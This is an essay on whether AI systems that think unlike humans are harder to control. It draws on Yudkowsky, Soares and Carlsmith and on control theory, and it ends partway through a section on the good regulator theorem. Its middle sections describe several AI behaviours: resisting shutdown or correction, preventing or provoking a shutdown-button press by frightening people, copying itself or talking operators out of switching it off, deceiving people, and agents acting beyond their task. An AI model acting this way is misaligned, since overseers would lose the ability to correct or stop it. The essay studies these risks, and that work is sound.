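# Does non-humanlike cognition make a system harder to control?

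## What it means to control a system and to call its thinking non-humanlike

Non-humanlike cognition is information processing that differs from a human's in its mechanism, concepts, goals or behaviour. Many writers on artificial intelligence call such processing "alien", and some argue that people could not control a powerful system that worked this way. Whether they are right depends partly on what "control" and "non-humanlike" mean, since each term covers several things that can occur separately.

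Two familiar cases count against the simplest version of the argument, that a system is harder to control if it doesn't think like a human. The first is Stockfish, a chess program that searches through far more positions before each move than any human player could. On the fastest hardware it searches more than 500 million a second, according to its developers, and even on an old computer it is stronger than any human player. Yet anyone running the program can interrupt its calculation by typing "stop" and close it by typing "quit". The second case is human beings, whom parents, employers and police forces struggle to control even though their thinking is humanlike. Minai (2025) observes in *Bounded Alignment* that nobody expects other people, or even pets, to behave perfectly, however much training they have had.

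These cases do not refute the argument. A chess program such as Stockfish can do little besides play chess, and people are hard to control partly because other people rightly refuse to use every means available. But if non-humanlike thinking makes a system harder to control, it must do so in a way that does not apply to Stockfish.

### Five abilities that make up control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. An overseer is the person, team or institution that tries to do this. An overseer must be able to say what the system should do, predict what it will do, notice its errors, correct them, and stop the system.

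People who hire a builder might ask for "a bright kitchen with more cupboards." That request omits nearly everything they care about, such as still having water in the upstairs bathroom afterwards. The builder fills the gaps because he has a kitchen himself and knows what people use one for. A specification is a statement of what a system should do, such as a builder's drawings or the objective in a computer program, and few specifications are complete.

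To predict the builder's work, the couple need to know roughly what he will do without asking them. For example, they might expect him to choose the screws himself but telephone before he takes down a wall. Noticing errors is harder than it sounds, because they can easily see crooked tiles but not bad wiring behind fresh plaster. Correcting an error takes a builder who is able and willing to redo the work.

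Control over a system depends partly on whether people can manage without it and whether they can stop it in time. A couple renovating their kitchen can dismiss their builder on any morning they like, but if the sink is in the garden and the water is off, they will have no kitchen until they find someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for organisations, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Dismissing the builder also does not put back a wall that he took down an hour ago. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI development, holds that control over an irreversible decision exists only where someone can step in before the point of no return.

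That paper also separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone could in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control depends on whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. If a landlord holds the contract with the builder, the couple may see the bad wiring and be unable to do anything about it. The reason is the contract rather than how the builder thinks.

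The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out a similar list in the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, which begins to apply to high-risk systems in December 2027. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The list does not include specifying what the system should do, because the rule takes its intended purpose as given.

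Safety engineers picture control as a loop. A sensor measures a process, a controller compares the measurement with its model of how the process works and chooses an action, and an actuator carries the action out. When a couple supervises a builder tiling their kitchen, their idea of how the builder works is the model, their inspection of the tiles is the sensor, and their phone call to the builder is the actuator. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this picture to AI and stress that such a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. So an accident in a system with a non-humanlike component is not by itself evidence that the component's non-humanlike thinking caused it.

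*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition of control: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. The argument about non-humanlike cognition concerns only control of a particular system, but the paper's observation that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone applies there too. For example, a couple may have a good deal of control over their builder while their next-door neighbour has none.

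### Four levels of human-likeness

A system can also resemble people in one respect, such as its concepts, and differ from them in another, such as its mechanism. Its mechanism is the series of steps that turns input into output, such as nerve cells firing or transistors switching. Its concepts are the categories into which it sorts what it encounters. Its goals are the outcomes it works towards, if any. Its behaviour is what it does in a given situation, including its mistakes. Two systems that succeed in nearly all the same cases can make very different mistakes.

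A pocket calculator adding up a restaurant bill runs on electronic switches, a mechanism that has almost nothing in common with a brain. Its concepts are partly humanlike. It works with decimal digits and school arithmetic because its designers built them in, but nothing inside it stands for money or a meal. It has no goals in any useful sense. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that every system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, but describing the calculator as aiming at the correct total adds nothing to an account of what its buttons do.

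The calculator's results match a careful waiter's to the penny except when one of them makes a mistake, and their mistakes differ. A tired waiter may forget to carry a one. A cheap calculator may show 0.9999999 when someone divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3, which no waiter would write on a bill. The calculator is therefore quite unlike a person in mechanism, partly like one in concepts, and very like one in everyday results. It has no goals, and its owner controls it completely.

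Arguments about alien minds often do not specify whether they mean a system's internal parts or its behaviour. They also tend to use "alien" for systems that are merely unfamiliar, hard to see into or very capable, which are separate matters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against inferring strange behaviour from strange parts. Human behaviour also comes from a complex tangle of heuristics and circuits, so a tangle inside a machine does not set it apart from people.AI circuits that work differently from human ones are not enough to show that the system will behave strangely either. Carlsmith focuses on how far the whole system's behaviour departs in practice from that of a more human-like alternative.

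Carlsmith gives the example of image-recognition systems, which can misclassify doctored pictures that would fool no human. This suggests that they sort images by somewhat inhuman means, yet they are reliable enough for real use. Judging a system by its behaviour in this way fits Carlsmith's wider case that AI with rather strange motives could be safe. However, an overseer can judge behaviour only from the situations in which someone has observed it, and the mechanism may matter a good deal in other situations.

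### Neural networks, training and language models

Most of the systems that prompt these arguments are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of many small processing units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a network for images, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

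Training sets a network's weights automatically. A computer runs the network on one example after another, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developers do not choose how the finished network performs its task, and they may not know how it does so. Stockfish uses such a network to evaluate positions. For version 19, its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that another neural network had scored, so the training did not directly use human opinions of those positions.

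A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a vast amount of text, usually to predict the next word or part of a word. They then train it further for use, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They can also turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to other software, so that it can create files or take actions on the web in pursuit of a goal with little or no human oversight.

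Like the calculator, a language model is humanlike on some of the four levels and not on others, though in a different way. Its mechanism only loosely resembles a brain. Its concepts may be fairly human. Carlsmith finds this plausible because developers start its training on so much human writing, which is full of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. But a system can represent honesty accurately without being honest, so human concepts do not guarantee human goals.

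### Goals, reach and changed conditions

Goal-directedness means choosing actions because of their likely outcomes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives conditions for identifying it in a machine, including the ability to represent how actions lead to outcomes and to generate actions toward an objective. A calculator does neither, whereas a chess engine compares the positions its moves would produce and picks the move with the best prospects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats a chess program as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and contrasts it with a language model that has learned only to reproduce the patterns of human text and so has no preferred outcome. Developers typically add goal-directedness later, when they train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

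This property differs from skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much of its ability a system actually puts to use on a task:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full ability − random score)

Suppose random actions would earn 10 points, full use of the system's abilities would earn 90, and the system earns 50. Its goal-directedness on the task is (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 0.5. Even a weak system scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully, and any system that does no better than chance scores 0, however capable it is. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the system could do.

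Goals also vary in complexity. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades this in six levels, from systems with no goal to systems that generate their own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. A chess engine belongs near the bottom because it has a single goal. The builder belongs near the top, since he divides "redo the kitchen" into dozens of smaller jobs, puts them in order, and sometimes infers what the couple meant.

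Reach is what a system can affect, how fast, and with whose authority. Stockfish calculates very quickly, but it outputs only a short line of text such as "e2e4", which moves a pawn two squares, and nothing happens until a person or another program acts on it. If the couple give their builder a set of keys, a credit card and permission to sign for deliveries, his reach grows but his mind stays the same. The same is true of a language model given access to a company's email and bank account.

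An overseer can often limit what a system can do without understanding it at all, for example by not giving it a credit card. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats restricting the actions open to an AI system as one way of making it less dangerous. The overseer also does not have to approve every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to reduce the work of human supervisors, provided that these measures still constrain the system when conditions change.

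A distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which a system was trained or tested to different ones. The builder faces one if, after fitting forty kitchens in new flats, he opens up a wall in a cottage from 1780 and finds a gas pipe that no plan shows. The couple can roughly predict that he will stop work and call someone who knows about gas, because they can imagine what they would do in his place.

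Predictions based on how a person would act are less reliable for a system that resembles people less. Carlsmith accepts that strange motivations make it harder for humans to predict how a system will act in a new case, but sees resemblance to a person as only one possible source of confidence. Researchers can also train a system under one set of conditions, test it under others and see how well its good behaviour holds up.

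## The argument that a non-humanlike mind cannot be controlled

The couple could guess what their builder would do about an unexpected gas pipe because they could imagine being in his place. Several writers on AI argue that nobody could make such a guess about a powerful machine, so people couldn't control it. They differ on whether the strangeness lies in the machine's thoughts, in whatever gives it its abilities, or in what it wants.

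### Thoughts that would not translate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave one of the bluntest statements of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods.

Item 25 on the list is about opacity, an overseer's inability to find out what a system is computing or why. A neural network's weights fill huge grids of numbers called matrices, and Yudkowsky writes that nobody knows what is going on inside them. Researchers can plot which words a language model attends to at each layer, but they can't learn from the plot whether the model was planning to kill them.

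Yudkowsky separately claims in item 33 that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use. His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. He thought that even someone who could interpret the numbers inside the model would very likely find "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".

Better tools for inspecting neural networks would answer item 25, the concern that we can't see what happens inside them, but not item 33, the concern that we wouldn't understand what we saw. Similarly, a locksmith could open a diary written in a private language, but its new owner still couldn't read it without a dictionary.

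One objection is that language models learn from human writing, so their thoughts should be fairly human. Yudkowsky answers that words record only the surface of human thinking. No dataset contains the processes underneath, and a system may learn to predict the words by some other process. Experiments can show how strange language models' concepts are, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on this since 2022.

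Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect translation of a system's thoughts would not give people control, because noticing a problem is not enough to correct it. Engineers who discovered that a moderately capable system was plotting against them would still not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. If they penalised the system whenever a detector found a hostile thought, they would partly be training it to have fewer hostile thoughts and partly training it to have hostile thoughts that the detector misses.

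MIRI's list does not claim that any of this is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. But they don't have those hundred years, and they aren't free to fail repeatedly, because the first serious failure might kill everyone.

### Knowing a mind from the inside

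Item 33 does not explain why people can understand each other's thoughts. Another argument starts from that question and poses a dilemma about the first AI that can do almost any task, including long ones, at least as well as a person competent at that task. If that AI works internally much as people do, it may become far more capable very quickly. If it works very differently, people will struggle to understand what it is trying to do. A real system could fall somewhere between, so the dilemma applies most strongly to systems at either extreme.

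To "work as people do" in this sense, an AI has to share most of the underlying processes that give people their general abilities. Nobody can yet describe most of those processes. The AI need not get angry, grow old or be slow at arithmetic.

People normally understand one another by finding a similar thought in themselves. If a woman sees a colleague look into his empty coffee cup and stand up, she knows that he is going to the kitchen. She doesn't need a theory of his brain, because an empty cup means much the same to her. It has that meaning for both of them because of the other things they know, such as what kettles do. If an AI didn't share this background, she might work out correctly that it was thinking about a cup and still have no idea what it would do next.

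An overseer whose own mind has no counterpart to the system's thinking can rely only on the system's past behaviour and rules of thumb drawn from it. These work while the system keeps doing the same kind of thing, but on a new kind of problem, small errors in the overseer's understanding can become large ones. Conflicts between parts of the system may matter for the first time and be resolved in ways nobody foresaw. A system with general abilities would often meet new kinds of problems, for example when it learned a new field or invented a new tool. A couple who hire a builder, by contrast, can expect him to stop if he finds a gas pipe in a wall, even if they have never found one themselves, because they share his caution.

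The overseer could instead study the system until she understood its workings explicitly. Psychologists have been trying to do this for human minds for well over a century and are far from finished, even though they have human minds themselves. With a non-humanlike mind, they would have only its parts, its history, and its inputs and outputs to study.

The argument allows that familiarity may be enough to manage a strange system whose conditions never change. Stockfish is a clear example, since the rules of chess are the same in every game. Similarly, a baker who has used one oven for twenty years knows that the left side runs hot, and he needs no theory of heat unless he moves to another bakery.

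Norms are another exception, because they can constrain behaviour regardless of what produces it. Two companies can hold each other to a contract without understanding each other's directors, and the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. It is less clear how anyone could write norms that keep binding a mind as it grows without understanding what drives that mind.

An AI that did work like a person would be easier to understand, but its developers could improve it in ways nobody can improve a person. They could let it hold many more ideas in mind at once, and if ideas are most useful in combination, the gain might be more than proportional. They could copy one scientist's most productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds. A human researcher finds out only once or twice in a lifetime whether a thirty-year project was worth starting, but a mind that didn't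 age could learn from many such projects. Its overseers might have very little time to react to such improvements.

Developers can copy and enlarge any software, whether or not it thinks like a human. A non-humanlike system might therefore grow as fast as a humanlike one, and its overseers would have to deal with both its growth and its unfamiliar thinking. The argument gives good reasons to expect that overseers would predict such a system badly in new conditions, but they might still be able to stop it or limit what it can access.

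Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, supports a more cautious version of this argument in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, people cannot assume it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. This doesn't imply that the system will behave badly. He adds that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply what they learn to new situations. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

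### Strange motives in a superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the strangeness in what the AI wants. Carlsmith, whose essay on human-like motives is partly a review of the book, reduces its central argument to four steps:

1. Anything like current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
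2. What such a system most wants is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to them.

Support for step 1 comes largely from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people desires for things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and rich food, rather than a simple desire to leave as many as possible. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares pointed out how particular these desires are. People like ice cream frozen and not melted, for example, although melting removes none of the calories. He expects training to leave AI systems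 caring about similarly odd things that happened to go along with reward.

Carlsmith finds step 1 plausible but doubts the analogy. Natural selection could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model picks up human concepts early in its training, so its developers can target those concepts when they shape its behaviour later. By November 2025, some AI systems had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but Carlsmith found that they had mostly done so for reasons a person would recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a really strange goal.

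Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about human concepts on a page of their book's website whose title begins *If AIs are trained on human data*. They agree that training on human data gives human concepts a better chance of mattering to an AI, but say that it doesn't help much. They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the spelling corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but still astronomically unlikely to produce either. Similarly, they argue, an AI's drives might bear some relation to human concepts and still miss the narrow target of caring in exactly the right way.

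The width of the target depends on what the AI is for. Carlsmith points out that one could replace "strange drives" in step 1 with "motives that are not exactly right" without changing the rest of the argument. The worry would then be an older one, that human values are fragile when something optimizes very hard for a slightly wrong version of them. For example, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might find the single best afternoon anyone could have and repeat it forever.

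Carlsmith notes that the usual theoretical case for fragile values also predicts disaster from small differences between two people, if one of them could remake the universe as they liked. He accepts that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another. But if the argument's predictions about humans are implausible, its defenders need to explain what is different about AI. Otherwise, people should worry about all-powerful humans too.

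### Rulers and assistants

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that people might try to build. A sovereign AI would have values so good that people could let it optimize the whole future without being able to correct it. A corrigible AI would have imperfect values but would accept correction and shutdown. The reference entry *Corrigibility* (2025) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with attempts to correct it or its makers' mistakes, even when it seems to have reasons to interfere. A more strongly corrigible agent would rebuild its shutdown button if someone destroyed it.

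Carlsmith published his reply to the book in November 2025, shortly before he joined the AI developer Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that strange motives would be fatal in a sovereign AI. However, he thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions safely. Such a system must refuse what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, preventing people from changing its values, or taking over the world, but it does not need to want the right future. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would go rogue in this sense, because it would take control.

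The refusal Carlsmith has in mind depends on the action itself rather than its results. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will not tell a lie today even if it would save her from telling five next week. Similarly, an AI could reject any action that doesn't follow its instructions, even if obeying now meant that someone would switch it off and it could not obey any later instructions.

Carlsmith argues that this kind of motive can be less humanlike and still keep a system safe. He imagines two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produces the same behaviour throughout training. If the honest system is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power, the schmonest system may be safe too, provided the two concepts also agree in the cases that matter. Similarly, two friends may disagree about whether it is dishonest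 to praise a terrible haircut, but both can be relied on not to forge a will.

He draws a similar contrast between recognising a cat and producing the most cat-like image possible. A system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise ordinary cats quite well. But if it searched every possible image for the one that best fitted its concept, the oddity would probably dominate the result. A rule against rogue behaviour is more like recognition, because the AI uses it to filter out bad options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds.

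Carlsmith also questions whether an AI that wants power would try to seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be impossible to satisfy, so the AI could always do a little better with more resources. But an AI with some interest in taking over may have stronger reasons not to try. It may be averse to the methods, reasonably content with its situation, or likely to fail. Some interest would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for it. Carlsmith thinks developers can avoid that situation, at least for systems of intermediate ability, by restricting what those systems can do.

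Carlsmith still thinks strange motives are risky. They make a system harder to predict, and they could lead an AI to behave well in tests only to gain power later. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange systems smarter than people to turn down chances to seize control, and he hopes that less powerful AI systems will help researchers find a way to avoid doing so.

### Why an assistant might resist correction

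Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but they think attempts to build it will fail. They explain why in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If someone offered you a pill that would make you enjoy murder, you would refuse it because you care about people not being murdered, not just about how you would feel. They argue that an AI has a similar reason to protect its current goals, whatever they are.

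*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reprints more of the pair's online material, works through a small mathematical version of the problem. An AI scores possible outcomes with either U1, a function that rewards following instructions, or U2, which rewards shutting down cleanly. Pressing a button should switch the AI from U1 to U2.

Suppose the AI expects to score 10 under U1 if it carries on working and 0 if someone presses the button. While it still uses U1, it does best by keeping people away from the button or deleting the code that makes the button work. A programmer might try to fix this with a single function:

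V = U1 if nobody presses the button, and V = U2 if somebody does.

An AI that maximizes V has no incentive to resist shutting down once someone has pressed the button, but it does have an incentive to influence whether anyone presses it. If it expects a score of 10 from working and 6 from shutting down, it gains 4 by preventing the press. If a setback then cuts its expected score from working to 3, it gains 3 by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The programmer could rescale the functions so that both options score 10, but the next setback would make the scores unequal again.

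MIRI held workshops on this problem, and none of the mathematicians who attended found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares say this doesn't show that no solution exists, because the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. But they take the failure as a sign that accepting correction conflicts with effective planning, since an AI that is good at getting around obstacles will tend to get around its overseers' safeguards too.

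Carlsmith thinks this research has concentrated too much on agents that maximize one fixed score over time. An agent that refuses certain actions does not fit that description, and he doubts that capable AI has to fit it. But he agrees that pursuing a goal can conflict with obeying limits. An AI told to make money without lying may find a way to mislead customers that doesn't technically count as a lie. The AI will break the rule against lying when the stakes are high if the rule has too little weight, but it may become too cautious about lying to be useful if the rule has too much.

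A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised an objection that makes human-likeness relevant again. People who keep to their principles often do so because of how they see themselves, and the commenter suggests that the human brain rewards them for seeing themselves as decent. Developers mostly train AI to achieve results, so the commenter expects an AI's rules to remain outside its planning, where a clever enough system would work around them. If that's right, being non-humanlike could weaken the refusals that Carlsmith's proposal depends on.

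According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview, the researcher Max Harms proposes training an AI to have deference to human control as its only objective, with no moral values or other goals that could give it a reason to resist.

Evidence on how well trained refusals carry over to new situations is mixed. Pachocki describes a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents respected a limit against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Pachocki also warns that heavy training on very difficult goals can teach a well-behaved model to bend its principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Some people also bend their principles this way.

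Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to get much worse with superintelligence. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, also on their book's website, they argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face extreme cases because it would have options that no human or AI has had before. Similarly, almost everything in a modern supermarket would be an extreme food to someone who lived 50,000 years ago.

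Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the cases where it could do harm looked just like the cases where someone was checking. It is unclear whether companies would take the time to do this.

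### Which premises need strangeness

To see how much the argument depends on the mind being non-humanlike, imagine that the superintelligence is a software copy of an able politician. He thinks in human concepts and wants ordinary human things, but he is certain that he should be in charge. His developers have made him much faster and cleverer than anyone else.

Item 25 would apply to him, because the numbers encoding his brain would be no easier to read than a language model's. Item 33 would not, because someone who managed to read his thoughts would recognise them. His overseers could also look for a similar ambition in themselves, and would have a fair idea of what he might do with an army. They would be less sure what he would do with abilities no human had ever had.

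Step 1 of the book's argument would be true of the politician if it required only motives that are not exactly right, but false if it required strange drives. Step 2 would be much less certain. Many people would hate to live in his ideal world, but it would probably contain friendship and music. Strange drives make a worthless future more likely, although a very determined optimizer with nearly human values might also produce one.

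Step 3 depends on the system's abilities, and the politician would be as capable as any other superintelligence. His overseers would also struggle to check plans too complicated for them to follow. The shutdown problem would be just as bad, because the calculation with U1 and U2 does not depend on whether the goals are human. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so a faithful copy of a person might well be harder to correct than a less humanlike machine that had never minded being switched off.

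## Unfamiliarity, opacity and capability as separate properties

The politician's mind would be opaque and highly capable, but familiar. Unfamiliarity, opacity and capability can each occur without the others, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

### What each one is and how to measure it

A system is unfamiliar to an overseer if the intuitions she formed by dealing with people predict its behavior badly. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the overseer as well as the system, so a chess engine can baffle a beginner but rarely surprise a coach who has used it for ten years. To measure it, one could ask the overseer to predict what the system will do in 100 new cases and what a skilled person would do in the same cases. If she is right about the person 85 times and about the system 60 times, the gap of 25 is a rough measure of how unfamiliar the system is to her.

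The remedy is experience and teaching. If the gap falls to 5 after she has worked with the system for three months, she has learned most of what she was missing. The test should include unusual cases, though, because she may learn to predict the system's routine work but still misjudge it when conditions change.

A system is opaque if its overseer cannot find out what it is computing or why, whether or not it resembles a person. One could measure opacity by hiding a fault in some copies of a program, such as a rule that undercharges every customer whose surname begins with Q, and asking an inspector to find the faulty copies by looking inside them. He would find the rule within a minute in a ten-line program, but in a large neural network he might do no better than guessing unless he had special tools. Opacity therefore also depends partly on the overseer and the tools he has.

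Inspecting a system reduces its opacity. Verification means checking an output against its specification without following how the system produced it. This leaves the system as opaque as before but makes the opacity matter less. For example, a customer can check a bill by adding it up herself, without knowing how the till works.

Capability is how well a system achieves results, either in one domain or across most of them. Researchers can measure it by giving the system and skilled people the same tasks and comparing their scores. A system doesn't become less capable when people gain experience with it or inspect how it works. Someone who has studied a chess engine for years and read every line of its code will still lose to it. Overseers can address capability by limiting what the system can do, for example by giving it fewer tools or less access. Most such limits restrict what the system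 can affect without making it less skilled, so an overseer who wants less skill has to use a weaker system.

### Seeing and steering a cart

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, treats seeing into a system and steering it as different abilities. Its simplest models have this form:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of numbers that describes the system at step t. The overseer supplies the input u(t) and reads the output y(t) from her sensors. The matrix A describes how the state changes if she does nothing, B describes how her input affects the state, and C describes which parts of the state her sensors measure.

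The system is controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if the overseer can work out its state from the inputs and outputs. Rudolf Kalman, the engineer who introduced the idea of observability, gave a test for each. If the state has n numbers in it:

- the system is controllable when the columns B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank n;
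- the system is observable when the rows C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked up, form a matrix of rank n.

The rank is the number of independent columns or rows. With n = 2 and a single input and sensor, the test is whether one column or row is a multiple of the other.

For example, the state of a cart rolling without friction along a straight rail is its position and speed. At each step, the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged.

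Suppose the overseer can push the cart, which changes its speed, and has only a speedometer. Then B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 1). The columns B and AB = (1, 1) are independent, so the cart is controllable. The rows C and CA = (0, 1) are identical, so it is not observable.

To move this cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10, she pushes it with a force of 10 and then −10. The speedometer reads 0, 10, 0. If the cart had started at position 3, the same pushes would have produced the same readings and left it at 13.

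Now suppose she has a ruler along the rail instead of a speedometer, and she can slide the cart but cannot change its speed. Then B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 0). The columns B = (1, 0) and AB = (1, 0) are identical, so the cart is not controllable. The rows C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1) are independent, so it is observable. If she leaves the cart alone and the ruler reads 4 and then 7, she knows its speed is 3. She can keep it in place by sliding it back 3 at every step, but she can never bring its speed to zero, so it will roll away as soon as she stops.

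Seeing a cart's state perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee control, and a cart can be controllable even if its overseer cannot see where it is. But "controllable" means only that the right pushes exist. To bring the cart with the speedometer to rest at 10 in two steps from position p and speed v, the overseer must make a first push of 10 − p − 2v. The speedometer gives her v but not p, so she cannot calculate it. She needs some feedback that depends on position, even if it is only a bell that rings as the cart passes the 10 mark.

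Opacity is therefore a disadvantage even when a system is controllable, but how much it matters depends on what the overseer wants. If she only cares that the cart never goes faster than 5, the speedometer is all she needs.

Experiments can also fail to uncover hidden parts of a system. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of it that is both controllable and observable. Someone who pushed a cart and read only its speedometer would learn that each push adds to the speed, but could never learn from the readings that the cart has a position. Gilbert (1963) noted that an unobservable system can behave in ways that nobody could discover from its outputs. Neural networks are not linear, so these results do not carry over directly, but they give a reason to doubt that testing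 a system from outside must eventually uncover everything about it.

Both of Kalman's tests assume that the overseer knows A, B and C, which she doesn't when a system is unfamiliar. A man who has only pushed crates across a warehouse floor might give the cart one push of 10 and expect it to stop at position 10. Five steps after he started, it would be at 40 and still rolling. He could make this mistake even with a perfect view of the cart and a good way of pushing it, but a few minutes' practice would correct it.

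### Requisite variety as an account of capability

Ashby (1956) described control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. Both can read a table of outcomes. D picks a row and R, seeing this, picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet, and R wins if it is one that R wanted.

Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. So if R always picks the same column, each row D picks leads to a different outcome. To get the same outcome from several rows, R has to use a different column for each. With 4 columns, R can get the same outcome from at most 4 rows. If D has 12 rows to choose from, R can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12 ÷ 4, or 3.

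Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different possibilities, usually written as a logarithm so that the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". If a controller has 4 responses (2 bits) to 16 possible disturbances (4 bits), at least 2 bits of variety remain, or 4 outcomes.

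R knows the whole table and sees every move before replying, so nothing in this game is opaque or unfamiliar to R. R can still lose because D has too many moves. If D is an AI system and R is its overseer, the disturbances are the harmful things the system might do and the responses are her countermeasures. A more capable system can usually do more kinds of things, so she can fail to control it even if she understands it completely.

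Variety is only part of capability, which also depends on how well a system chooses its moves. A random-number generator, for example, can produce an enormous variety of outputs but has no skill in choosing among them.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the principle is "a limited tautology", not a general law, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted some of this, since he wrote that the law owed nothing to experiment and concerned how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table. The practical problem is that many real cases do not satisfy his assumption about the columns.

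Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison. It has only two actions, which are to move about at random more or to do so less, yet it copes with quite complicated surroundings. The page adds a term K for buffering, which is variety that disappears without any response from the regulator:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

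A shell does this for a tortoise, which doesn't need a separate reply to every kind of bite.

A working off switch violates Ashby's assumption in a way that helps the overseer. Every row in the "switch it off" column has the same outcome, because the system is off whatever it was about to do, so one response is enough for a thousand disturbances. A locked door or a missing password has a similar effect, so an overseer can control a system even if she could never match each of its moves with one of her own.

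This advantage lasts only as long as every row in the column has the same outcome. If the system can copy itself to another computer or talk its operator out of pressing the switch, some rows will have a different outcome. The advantage also helps only an overseer who can manage without the system.

Ashby suggested other options for a regulator with too few responses. It can accept lower standards, become larger, or look for constraints, which are patterns that make the disturbances less varied than they seem. For instance, a bank might face thousands of different frauds, but if they all end in a transfer to a new account, it can check those transfers.

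### The good regulator theorem as an account of unfamiliarity

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. This looks like a proof that nobody can control a mind they do not understand. If the claim were true in the ordinary sense of "model", an overseer with a badly wrong picture of an unfamiliar system could not control it well until she corrected that picture.

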